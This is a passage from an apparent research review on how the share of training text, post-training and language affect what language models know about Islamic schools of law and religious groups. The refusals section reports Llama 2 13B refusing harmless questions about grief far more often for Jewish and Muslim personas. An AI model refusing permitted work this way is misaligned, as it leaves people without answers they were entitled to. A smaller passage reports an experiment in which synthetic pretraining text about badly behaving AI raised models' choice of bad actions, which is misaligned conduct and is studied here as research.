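where α measures how quickly the error on web text falls as models grow. In one experiment the exponent was 1.152, against a predicted 1.283. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer. To learn facts a thousand times rarer, it would have to be about 400 times larger, which is a lot but nothing like five million. They found a broadly similar pattern in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency.

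A model that misses Maliki law is unlikely to be short of total capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that when a model sees each fact 1,000 times, about B/1.8 parameters are enough to store B bits of knowledge. If each of the four schools had 100,000 rulings of 10 bits each (invented figures), all 4 million bits would fit in about 2.2 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Under the threshold theory, these models would miss rulings because the rulings are too rare relative to the rest of the corpus.

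Even if a model learns each fact abruptly, once it appears often enough in the training data, the gap between schools can be gradual because some rulings appear far more often than others. Suppose that Hanafi rulings appear between 10 and 10,000 times each, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that every Maliki ruling appears a third as often as its Hanafi counterpart. A model learns every ruling that appears more often than its threshold and none that appear less often. The starting threshold of 1,000 appearances is invented, and the others are calculated from it using the measured exponent.

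| Model size | Threshold | Hanafi rulings learned | Maliki rulings learned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 33% | 17% | 16 points |
| 10 | 70 | 72% | 56% | 16 points |
| 100 | 5 | 100% | 94% | 6 points |

The first tenfold increase in model size more than doubles accuracy on both schools but leaves the gap between them unchanged. The gap shrinks only once the model has learned all the Hanafi rulings. So neither a persistent gap in much better models nor the absence of a gap in very large ones would refute the scarcity explanation.

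How a corpus repeats a fact also affects how well a model retains it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that taught twenty invented facts, one after another, to Qwen3-4B, an already pretrained model. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the earlier ones when the training text repeated the same statements, and 36.8% when it used varied examples. If pretraining works similarly, fifty differently worded fatwas on breaking the fast would teach the rule much better than fifty copies of one.

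Spreading the same amount of text over more rulings can also lower recall. Gu and colleagues raised one model's recall from near zero to about 40% by discarding almost half of the biographies and repeating the rest more often. When they kept slightly more of the biographies, 62.5%, recall was again near zero. A model could therefore differ in accuracy on two schools that have equal amounts of text. If one school's text repeats a few hundred everyday rulings and the other's covers the whole law once, the model should do better on the first school in a test of everyday rulings.

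### Removing the text and retraining

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) experimented on real training text, which is less tidy than invented biographies. They used the training text of two OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They picked facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France, and went back to an earlier saved copy of the model. In the next stretch of training text, they replaced the documents that mentioned both "France" and "Paris", then reran the training on that stretch.

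Accuracy on those facts fell, but remained 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term completely prevented the model from learning the facts, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so general damage to the model did not cause the effect. Moving relevant documents earlier in training also made the model learn the facts sooner.

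Because the effect is only partial, simple counts should be treated with caution. Passages that state a ruling clearly help, but the model also learns from earlier text and perhaps from documents that supply only part of the connection. For example, a search for "Maliki" near "funeral prayer" would miss a passage that describes a dispute without naming the school and another that says which jurists took which side, but a model could pick up some Maliki law from the two together.

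Nadkarni and colleagues also used this method on gender bias. They found professions for which a model did better with the stereotypical pronoun, swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions, and retrained. The bias decreased in both models. The frequency of an association can therefore affect a model's assumptions as well as the facts it can recall, and its default choices depend on those assumptions. All of these experiments covered short stretches early in pretraining, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain at the end.

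### When the training text disagrees

For prevalence, the most relevant experiments give a model two or more consistent systems of answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems that came with both correct answers and wrong ones. In some of the training sets the errors were random, and in others they followed a consistent false rule. When a consistent false rule supplied half of the answers, models from 3.5 million to 3.08 billion parameters divided the probability roughly evenly between the false answers and the correct ones. (One false rule of a different construction did lose out to the correct answers.)

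When 60% of the text followed the false rule, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. The false rule was consistent, as a school of law is, so this experiment is a closer parallel than the training sets with random errors. The parallel is limited because no scholars argue for a false arithmetic rule, and Krestnikov lists real competing systems of knowledge as an open problem. The percentages also count pairs and don't measure probability, so they show that the model tends to prefer the majority rule but not how strongly.

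Krestnikov also shows that the number of ways to express an answer matters. If half of the text gives one answer and the other half is split between several, the first will appear to be preferred when compared with any one of the others. The same could happen between schools. Suppose that 40% of the relevant text calls a marriage without a guardian "valid", while three other schools account for 20% each and call it "void", "invalid" and "not binding" respectively. A model that always gives its most likely wording would answer "valid", although the schools that reject the marriage account for 60% of the text.

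Prevalence might also affect questions that do name the school. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on two kinds of statement that shared most of their words but ended differently, such as "Happy New" followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" followed by "Day". They made one kind 2 to 100 times more common than the other. The models often gave the more common ending in place of the correct one, even though the prompt contained the word that should have ruled it out.

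They measured the error as a ratio R. Its numerator is how often the model gives the common ending when the prompt calls for the rare one, and its denominator is how often it gives the common ending when that is correct. If the common statements are P times as frequent as the rare ones, then

R = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants. Under this law, going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises the error as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Even a moderate lead in Hanafi text could then matter. The error also grew when the distinguishing word was a smaller part of the prompt. "Maliki" is a single word in what may be a long question about divorce, so the effect should be strongest on long questions. Anyone rerunning FiqhQA could check this by repeating the school's name at the end of each question.

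Zhang and colleagues found that larger models made more of these errors, whereas the threshold theory predicts that larger models learn rarer facts. Both can be true, because a model may learn more Maliki rulings and still replace some of them with Hanafi ones. But they suggest different changes in the accuracy gap as models grow, and testing several sizes of one model family on FiqhQA would help to show which effect is stronger. The synthetic data consisted of randomly chosen tokens, which may exaggerate the problem, since real Maliki and Hanafi texts differ in more than one word. Released models make errors of this general kind too. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that in roughly 40% to 70% of wrong answers, the model named something more popular than the correct answer.

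When training texts conflict, both the frequency of a claim and the style of the text it appears in can affect which claim a model reproduces. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that models learn faster from formal text with few spelling mistakes and tend to reproduce its claims over conflicting ones. They attribute this to the text's consistency with most of the training data. A well-edited encyclopedia might therefore influence a model more than the same number of words in a comment section.

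### Changing the share of a viewpoint

Training text may affect a model's opinions differently from its factual knowledge. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, including 104 that divided two religious groups. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each mixture.

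On questions covered in training, all three models exaggerated the imbalance, so a group with 70% of the examples got more than 70% of the agreement. The exaggeration remained when the team compared full probabilities instead of only the most likely answers, so it did not come only from how the models picked an answer. It mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On new questions, agreement moved in the same direction but by less, and levelled off once one group had more than about 70% of the examples.

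This was post-training on pretrained models, so it doesn't show that pretraining exaggerates in the same way. But it makes one explanation of the Indian wedding stories more plausible. If GPT-4 Turbo's pretraining text had a Hindu majority, a later stage of training could have turned that majority into near-total dominance.

The best pretraining experiment on viewpoint concerns the behavior that models predict for AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. For some models, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the text, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in difficult situations. They then had each model choose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant.

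| Pretraining text | Bad action, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Bad action, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

A small share of text can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, but the effect is not proportional to the volume of text, since adding about the same amount had a large effect in one direction and a small one in the other. The model trained on good-behaviour documents also still behaved better after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

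These results make it plausible that text about a religion could affect how warmly a model speaks of joining it. But the dose of synthetic text was very large. Religion as a whole made up 4.8% of the crawled text that Wettig and colleagues classified, so 1% of such a corpus equals about a fifth of its text on religion. Tice and colleagues also generated about 2,800 documents in each direction for every situation they covered. A small denomination is unlikely to have that many pages on a single question, such as whether a Hindu drawn to it should convert.

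Research on politics has produced similar findings, but it is only observational. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the stances in open training data correlate strongly with the models' stances, in most cases before post-training.

### How far knowledge carries over

Text on one school can help a model with another, because the schools often agree. As an invented example, suppose a model has learned 80% of Hanafi rulings and 40% of Maliki ones, and gives the Hanafi ruling whenever it hasn't learned the Maliki one. Suppose also that what it has learned of one school is unrelated to what it has learned of the other. If the schools agree on half of all questions, the model gets another 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24% of the Maliki questions right. Its Maliki score is then 64%, so a 40-point gap in learned rulings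 appears as a 16-point gap on the test. On questions where the schools disagree, the fallback would always be wrong, and the test would show the full 40-point gap.

Comparative law books reduce the imbalance more directly, since each entry sets out the positions of several schools. If a corpus has 300 passages that give only the Hanafi ruling on a question and 50 that give only the Maliki one, the ratio is 6 to 1. Adding 100 passages that give both rulings would change it to 400 to 150, or about 2.7 to 1. A short entry that lists four rulings also states the facts compactly. Gu and colleagues found that adding compact summaries of real Wikipedia biographies, equal to 30% of the original text, led to a twentyfold increase in the number of facts learned, without raising the share of biographies in the training mix.

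FiqhQA and IslamicMMLU both took their questions from encyclopedias of this kind. If a model trained on those encyclopedias, it had equal exposure to all four schools on the questions in the test, so its scores could hide a larger gap on other questions. Comparative text may also cause confusion, because a passage on the funeral prayer puts the word "Maliki" close to both rulings. It may also do little to balance a model's default answers, because the model learns how to answer questions that don't mention a school from sites that simply give one ruling, while pages that name all four schools mostly affect its answers to questions that do.

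Knowledge carries over much less well between languages. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a 572-million-parameter model that had learned English and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In one version, they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned any of 437 chosen people, places and other subjects. That model could answer Persian questions about these subjects only by using what it had learned in English or by guessing.

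Accuracy in Persian fell from 46.6% to 32.4%, not far above the English-only model's 26.0%. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made no difference. Of the facts it knew in English, the model got 41.5% of the internationally known ones right in Persian but only 25.0% of those about Persian culture, no better than the English-only model. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, compared with about 196,000 times for an internationally known one.

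Models may have the same problem transferring knowledge of fiqh from Arabic to English. Much of the detailed Maliki literature is in Arabic, and a model that learned it in Arabic may not be able to use it in English. That would fit GPT-4o's results on FiqhQA, where the Hanafi lead is much larger in English than in Arabic. But the Persian experiment tested only transfer out of English, and it used one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts.

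### The experiment that is missing

These experiments show that how often a fact appears in training text can affect how well a model recalls it. The effect holds for invented and real facts, and in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The experiments also make it likely that a model with two consistent systems of answers will lean towards the more common one. They can't establish that frequency caused GPT-4o's Hanafi lead, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its corpus had more Hanafi text, or whether the difference fell in a range where it mattered. If nearly all of the tested rulings were well above the threshold for both schools, even a threefold imbalance would have little effect on recall.

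A direct test would be to train two copies of an open model on corpora that are identical except that one has three times as much Hanafi as Maliki text and the other has the reverse. Let d be the effect of having the larger share, and b the effect of everything else that favours Hanafi answers, such as clearer rulings or a better answer key. If d is the same size for both schools, Hanafi's lead over Maliki is b + d in the first model and b − d in the second. Half the difference between the two leads is d, and half their sum is b.

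For example, if the Hanafi lead were 19 points in the first model and −5 in the second, the amount of text would account for 12 points of the first model's lead and everything else for 7. If the lead stayed at 19 points after the swap, the amount of text could not be the cause. The added text would have to cover the same topics in the same style, or the experiment could not separate the effect of its amount from that of its quality. Prevalence could be measured in the same way by asking both models questions that name no school.

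## Tracing answers back to training documents

Researchers can trace answers back to training documents by using a finished model whose corpus anyone can search. They collect the model's answers, count the training documents it could have learned each one from, and check whether the answers follow the counts. This avoids the expense of training two copies of a model with the shares of Hanafi and Maliki text swapped. Researchers have used this method for food, clothing, trivia and political opinions, but apparently not for religious rulings.

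### Food and clothing in 110 cultures

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) developed a method called MEMOED in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* and applied it to OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI, and Dolma, its pretraining corpus. They gave the model openings to complete, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". For each of 110 cultures, they collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing, and used a second language model to pick out the items named.

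They then searched Dolma for documents that mention both the item and the culture. A document counts as contributory if it is mainly about that culture. If it mentions the culture t times and all other cultures o times, its score is

log₂(t / o)

with a tiny constant added to o to avoid dividing by zero. At 0 or above, the culture gets at least as many mentions as all the others combined, and the document counts if the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that OLMo-7B processes at once. Between −1 and 0, they must appear within two sentences of each other. Below −1, the document doesn't count.

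The contribution score is the number of contributory documents divided by the number of all documents that mention the item. If 1,000 documents mention a dish and 300 of them are contributory for India, India's score is 0.3. Li and colleagues compute this score for every culture the model named the dish for, then convert each score to a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations. If a culture's z-score is at least 2.6, they call the dish memorised for that culture. If the model named the dish for five cultures or fewer, they instead pick the culture with the highest score, as long as it exceeds 1/110.

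By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the 2,370 different foods it named and 26% of the 1,002 different items of clothing for at least one culture. Counting repeats, memorised items made up only about 4% of the answers on food and under 1% on clothing. Most answers were items such as chicken, rice, jeans or T-shirts, which the model gave for at least half of the cultures.

Li and colleagues then compared these patterns with the corpus using rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

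| What they compared | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention a culture, and the number of items memorised for it | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Frequency of a generic item relative to memorised ones, and the number of cultures for which the model names it | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Documents on a culture and the topic, and how often the model gives that culture's items to others | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The model associated more items with cultures that had more training text, and it also attributed those items to other cultures. For example, it mentioned "kimono" in answers about Koreans. If the same pattern holds for schools of law, a model should sometimes present the Hanafi ruling as the Maliki one, and less often the reverse.

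### What the method builds in

The first correlation is partly a product of the method. Suppose a soup has no special link to any culture and appears at the same rate in text about each. The culture with the most documents will still have the most contributory documents for the soup, and so the highest contribution score. Items are therefore more likely to be classed as "memorised" for frequent cultures, even if the model has learned nothing particular about those cultures. The third correlation has the same problem because it also uses the items classed as memorised.

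The z-score test also cannot classify an item as memorised if the model named it for six or seven cultures. With n cultures, the highest possible z-score is √(n − 1), which is below the required 2.6 unless n is at least 8. Items named for five or fewer cultures are subject to a much easier test.

The word "hijab", the example closest to religion, shows a more serious difficulty. MEMOED classes it as memorised for Iran and treats its use in answers about Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia as borrowing from Iran. But women wear the hijab in all of these countries. Many of the documents behind the association concern politics and women's rights, so the method probably detected how much people write about the hijab in Iran. The same could easily happen with law. If the Hanafi and Maliki schools share a ruling but most passages on it are Hanafi, the method would label the ruling Hanafi and count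 a correct Maliki answer as an error borrowed from Hanafi text.

People from eight of the cultures checked the labels by judging which items were emblematic of their own culture. The agreement score, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food. This agreement supports the labels as descriptions of culture, but it doesn't show that particular documents caused the answers. The study is correlational and covers one small model and two topics. A partial rerun on a newer version of OLMo-7B gave similar or stronger correlations (0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing), though it covered only ten cultures.

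### Counting documents for each fact

Fiqh is easier to study this way than food because a model's answer about a ruling can be marked right or wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored answers this way in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They asked a later version of OLMo-7B for 1,197 facts in 12 languages, including Arabic, and counted the Dolma documents that contained both the subject and the answer. The correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

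That figure describes groups of facts with similar counts, because the model either recalls a single fact or doesn't. It also pools the languages, and English has both high counts and by far the best recall. For individual facts within one language, the count is a much weaker predictor of recall. Liu and colleagues looked for the cut-off in document count that best separated recalled facts from missed ones in each language. In Arabic, the best cut-off was 3,485 documents, which sorted 988 of the 1,197 facts correctly. But the model missed 987 of the Arabic facts, so predicting failure every time would have been correct for only one fewer. After they removed facts that look identical in several languages, the cut-off beat making the same prediction for every fact by half a point in English and by about 5 points in Spanish, the largest gain in any language.

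Frequency may still matter, because most of the facts hardly appear in Arabic in Dolma, which left little variation for the counts to explain. Given this result, a similar study of fiqh should compare its predictions with a constant guess and never pool English and Arabic without controlling for language.

The facts included 125 about religion. The model often got rare facts right in languages other than English, and these successes were concentrated in categories with few possible answers, such as religion and continent. Liu and colleagues attribute them mainly to transfer from English, but guessing probably contributed too. A model with no training data about the funeral prayer for an absent person would still have an even chance of guessing correctly whether a school prescribes it.

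More text doesn't always help, either. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) had models pick out the names of Arab and Western places, foods and people from short texts. In Arabic, Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B identified 81% of Arab locations and 96% of Western ones. In English, it identified 99% and almost 100%. Accuracy in Arabic was low for names that appear fewer than ten times in a large web corpus, and it fell again for names that appear more than a million times. Many of the most frequent names are also ordinary words, such as *makloube*, a dish whose Arabic name also means "flipped".

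Naous and Xu used mC4, a public web corpus, as a stand-in because the training corpora of the models they tested had not been released by the developers. Their task also measures whether a model recognises a name, not what it knows about the thing named. For religious places, the gap between Arab and Western names was under one point in both languages, so the problem may not extend to religious vocabulary. "Maliki" is a plausible exception, since its usual Arabic spelling can also mean "owners of". This second meaning would inflate any count of the word and might make the school harder for a model to recognise.

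### Searching for exact wording

A researcher can start from a model's answer and search the training corpus for its wording, instead of counting documents for a chosen fact. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models across 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool finds the longest match for any part of an answer by looking up where that part would fall in the list. It keeps the longest and rarest matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes under five seconds.

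A match can show that a particular fatwa was in the corpus, which no one outside OpenAI can establish for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer. A model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of other pages, and a language model used as a judge rated only 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

Exact matching also misses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 paper, found that renaming the variables in computer code broke long matches into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first. Religious answers would often have the same problem. A model that has read "it is not prescribed to pray over one who is absent" may write "Malikis don't hold this prayer without the body", and the two share no useful string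 of words.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) used OLMoTrace on more than 26,000 answers to moral questions in English and smaller sets in Arabic and four other languages. Only about 3% of the tokens in the English answers matched the retrieved text, mostly in the reasoning rather than the verdict. They conclude that the model draws on general patterns and does not reproduce documents. That may be right, but a model that learned a verdict from specific documents and reworded it would also have a low match rate.

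### Estimating the effect of a document

Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how an answer's probability would change if a document were missing from the corpus, without retraining the model. If L is the model's error, n the number of training documents, d a document and q an answer, then removing d changes the error on q by roughly

(1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

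Each ∇L is a gradient, which lists how much the error would change with a small change to each of the model's parameters. H describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. The score is large and positive when training on d moves the parameters in a direction that makes q more probable, so a high score suggests that the answer depends on that document. Unlike exact matching, this method can find a paraphrase or a page in another language.

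The calculation takes a lot of computation because it needs a gradient for every document. Liu and colleagues, who built OLMoTrace, call it intractable for trillions of tokens. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes an approximation called TrackStar that scored all 365 million passages of a 160-billion-token corpus for a model with 8 billion parameters. OLMoTrace searches a corpus about 29 times as large. Since the computation TrackStar needs grows in proportion to the size of the corpus and the model, money may now be the main obstacle.

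The estimates also need checking. The related-work review in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that no single method does best on every task, and that the most influential passages often don't state the fact in question, though this mismatch shrinks in larger models. The only sure check is to remove the high-scoring documents and retrain the model, which took about 5,700 hours of GPU time for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

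Maliki text could still be important even if an influence study of fiqh found that a Maliki answer drew mostly on general pages about prayer. Those pages may have taught the model the vocabulary, while a few Maliki passages supplied the ruling.

### What exists on religion

As early as 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report on OpenAI's GPT-2, suggested that the model linked "God" with Christian text because its training data may have contained more of it. The report did not trace the link to training documents.

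*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) finds that a few prominent websites dominate the references chatbots give in answers about Islam. This finding is useful to users, who may end up on those sites. But a chatbot can name a site that it found through a live search, or one that it learned of only from mentions elsewhere, so the references don't show what was in the training text.

Attitude gaps require a different kind of count, such as the one Ceron and colleagues used to study political content. They classified samples of documents from the corpora of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia as supporting or opposing positions on eight policy issues. They calculated a corpus's stance on each issue as the number of supporting documents minus the number opposing, divided by the total of both. The corpora's stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' own. For religion, researchers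 could classify documents by whether they encourage or discourage joining each of the 14 groups in the conversion study, then compare the result with each group's J − L.

The political result is weaker evidence of a causal link than a correlation of 0.88 would usually be. Each correlation is calculated from just eight issues, and Pythia's could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.93. The corpora's stances are also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model's stances correlate at 0.90 with those of its own corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least 0.74. So a high correlation doesn't show that a model learned its opinions from its own corpus.

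### A tracing study for the schools of law

A study of fiqh could combine the best parts of these methods. OLMo 3 is a natural choice because its corpus is public, and researchers should test the version that has only been through pretraining. FiqhQA could supply the questions and reference answers. Atif and colleagues chose established rulings over fatwas, which depend more on the questioner's circumstances, so the answers should be fairly easy to look for in a corpus.

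For each ruling, the researchers would count the passages that state it and attribute it to the school, by name or through the source, and check a sample by hand. They would also count passages that give the same ruling for another school, which may help the model, and passages that give the opposite ruling, which may mislead it.

MEMOED's own threshold would not work here. With four schools, no z-score can exceed √3, or about 1.7, and if two schools share a ruling equally and the others have no text on it, their z-scores are only 1. A regression suits the problem better. If p is the probability of a correct answer and c the number of passages that state the ruling for the named school, the basic model is

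log(p / (1 − p)) = question + language + school + b × log(1 + c)

The question term accounts for whatever makes a question hard for all four schools, so b depends on comparisons within a question. b is positive if the model tends to answer correctly for the rulings with more passages. The school term measures how much of a school's lead remains after accounting for the counts. In a hypothetical case where b is 0.5 and both counts are large, a school with three times as many passages on a ruling as another school has 1.7 times the odds of a correct answer. If accuracy were 40% for the school with fewer passages, it would be 54% for the other.

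The question term can't account for difficulty specific to one school, such as when a Maliki ruling has three exceptions and the Hanafi one has none. To measure this difficulty, researchers could also give the model a passage containing the ruling and check whether it still answers incorrectly. The regression should also include the two extra counts.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| b is clearly positive, and the gap between schools mostly disappears once the counts are included | Supports the data explanation |
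| The Hanafi lead reverses on questions where Maliki passages are more numerous | Strong support, since a general advantage for Hanafi law can't explain it |
| The Hanafi lead is just as large where the counts are equal or favour the Maliki school | Counts against it |
| b is near zero, although the counts are accurate and vary widely | Counts against it, unless nearly all rulings are too rare or too common for the counts to matter |

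The reversal would be the most informative result, because famous disputes may be both widely discussed and easy to learn, which alone could make b positive. A value of b near zero needs more careful interpretation, because errors in the counts push b towards zero. A sloppy search could therefore make the data explanation look wrong when it isn't.

An open model may also answer too few questions correctly, since the small models in FiqhQA did poorly. Questions that the model gets wrong for every school contribute nothing to b. Researchers could measure how much probability the model gives to several wordings of each school's ruling when the question names the Maliki school, rather than grading written answers. The OLMo corpora are mostly English, so the Arabic half may need a different open model.

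To study default choices, researchers would remove the school's name from the question and compare each ruling's share of the answers with its share of the training passages. If a ruling with 60% of the passages gets 90% of the answers, the model is amplifying an imbalance in its training text. If the ruling with fewer passages appears in most of the answers, something other than the number of passages explains the model's choice.

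Even a clear result would be correlational, but researchers could use it to choose which passages to alter in a retraining experiment, which would make the experiment much smaller.

### Models with undisclosed corpora

Nobody outside OpenAI can run this study on GPT-4o, because c is unknown for every ruling. Influence functions cannot be used either, since they need the model's parameters as well as the documents. Abdelaal and colleagues could not determine whether the models they tested had seen their source texts (the Qur'an, hadith and al-Jaziri's work on the four schools) during training. They argue that the wide spread of scores on the Qur'an questions makes simple memorisation unlikely, but larger models memorise more, so we would expect a spread with or without memorisation.

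Outsiders can use an open corpus as a stand-in for a model's training data, as Naous and Xu did. But this gives every model the same counts, even if one company has licensed a library of Arabic law books that another lacks.

Companies that keep their training data private can still trace answers themselves. Liu and colleagues note that OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data. OpenAI could count the passages in its training data on FiqhQA's 480 rulings and publish only the totals, which would reveal very little about the rest of the data.

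## Post-training, language and retrieval as other causes

Even a complete count of the pretraining text would not fully explain an assistant's answer. Post-training can introduce uneven treatment, hide a bias the model learned in pretraining, or turn a slight bias into a strong one. The answer can also change with the language of the question or the passages retrieved, even when the model stays the same.

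### Muslims and violence

The best-known case of religious bias in a language model comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 without post-training. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reports that when GPT-3 completed the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, 66 completions contained violent words. The rate for Christians was 13–15%, and Israelsen and colleagues later summarised the range for other religious groups as 5–15%. GPT-3 also completed an analogy about the word "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

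Abid and colleagues identified violence with a crude word list that included "shot", so a joke about two shots of vodka would count as violent. But they used the same list for every group, so it can hardly explain a gap of 50 points. GPT-3 had only been through pretraining, so its association of Muslims with violence must have come from that stage. The association probably reflects what the training text said about Muslims more than how much it said.

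Putting a sentence such as "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt reduced violent completions to an average of 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% for the six most effective ones. "Calm" made little difference, while "luxurious" worked well because it turned the stories towards money and expensive restaurants. The adjectives seem to have changed the subject of the stories without removing the association between Muslims and violence.

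OpenAI then trained a successor, InstructGPT, on human ratings, partly to reduce toxic output. According to *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022), InstructGPT wrote much less toxic text but hardly improved on general tests of bias. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023), Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney found few violent completions and only a weak bias when the prompt used the word "Muslims". When they instead used common names associated with each religion, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold and the bias against Muslims was clear. Post-training had apparently suppressed the model's response to the word "Muslims" but left much of the association between Muslims and violence in place.

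Hemmatian and colleagues next tested ChatGPT. When the prompt used the label, its bias was much stronger than InstructGPT's but weaker than GPT-3's. Part of the drop from GPT-3 came from a stricter definition of violence. They conclude that the effect of debiasing faded as OpenAI continued development. They may be right, but OpenAI could also have changed the pretrained model, and we can't tell from the completions which change mattered.

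Newer results are mixed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) adapted the comparison to loan applications, using GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. It found only small differences, most of which favoured Muslim applicants, including over Jewish applicants when the application stated the religion and over Christian applicants when only a name hinted at it. Post-training for fairness in finance could explain this, but so could the task, since a loan application may not trigger the association with violence.

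The conversion study found Sunni and Shia Islam close to balance on average, but it measured advice, not stories. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed a closer follow-up to the GPT-3 test in *MIRAGE*, with six newer models and tasks such as summarising refugee claims. But the paper labels the numbers in its results table "illustrative placeholders", so it doesn't yet show whether the old bias persists.

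### Refusals

Pretrained models mostly continue the text they receive, and models learn to decline requests largely during post-training. Refusing requests about some religious traditions more often than others is therefore more direct evidence of a post-training cause than writing uneven stories about them.

In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told seven models to answer as a person of a given religion and name the main emotion that person would feel in each of 7,586 situations, such as a grandmother's death. Meta's Llama 2 13B refused 55.6% of the time for Jewish personas and 31.8% for Muslim ones, compared with 8.5% for Protestants, 7.8% for Hindus and 6.2% for Catholics. It almost never refused for Buddhists or people without a religion. The newer Llama 3 8B refused about 7–8% of the time for Jews and Muslims, and Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o almost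 never refused for anyone.

A shortage of text doesn't explain this pattern, since Llama 2 13B refused more often for Christians than for Buddhists. Llama 2 70B rarely refused for any group, although Meta pretrained it on the same text as the 13B version. Most likely, safety training taught some models to be careful about groups that are common targets of abuse, and this caution spread to harmless questions about grief. Pretraining may still have contributed. If a model has mostly learned the word "Jewish" from arguments about antisemitism, a lesson about avoiding abuse could more easily spread to any question containing the word.

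Refusals can also protect a group. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) tested how often GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused to write harmful text about 41 groups, using the same 800 templates for each group. Among the ten religious groups, every model refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Refusals were also among the least frequent for Christians and atheists, so the models complied more often with requests for abuse about them. There is surely far more English text on Christianity than on Taoism, yet refusals gave both groups little protection.

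GPT-4o never refused in the emotion test but refused unevenly here, so a single refusal rate can't describe a model. In *FairI Tales*, which covers Indian identities, models had particularly low refusal rates for religious stereotypes, though the test also counted choosing both identities, or neither, as a refusal. Developers may have focused their safety training on stereotypes familiar in the United States.

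### Testing a model before and after post-training

The most direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training is to ask a pretrained model and the assistant made from it the same questions. This comparison is difficult because pretrained models follow instructions badly. Suppose that a pretrained model answers 10% of Hanafi questions and 8% of Maliki ones correctly, and that the assistant scores 56% and 37%. (The first two figures are invented.) Post-training seems to have widened the gap from 2 points to 19. But the pretrained model may already have learned more Hanafi than Maliki law and failed to answer in the required form. Comparing the probabilities that each version assigns to the possible rulings would largely avoid this problem.

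Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared probabilities in this way on 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys. They scored how closely a model's distribution of answers matched a group's as

1 − W / (N − 1)

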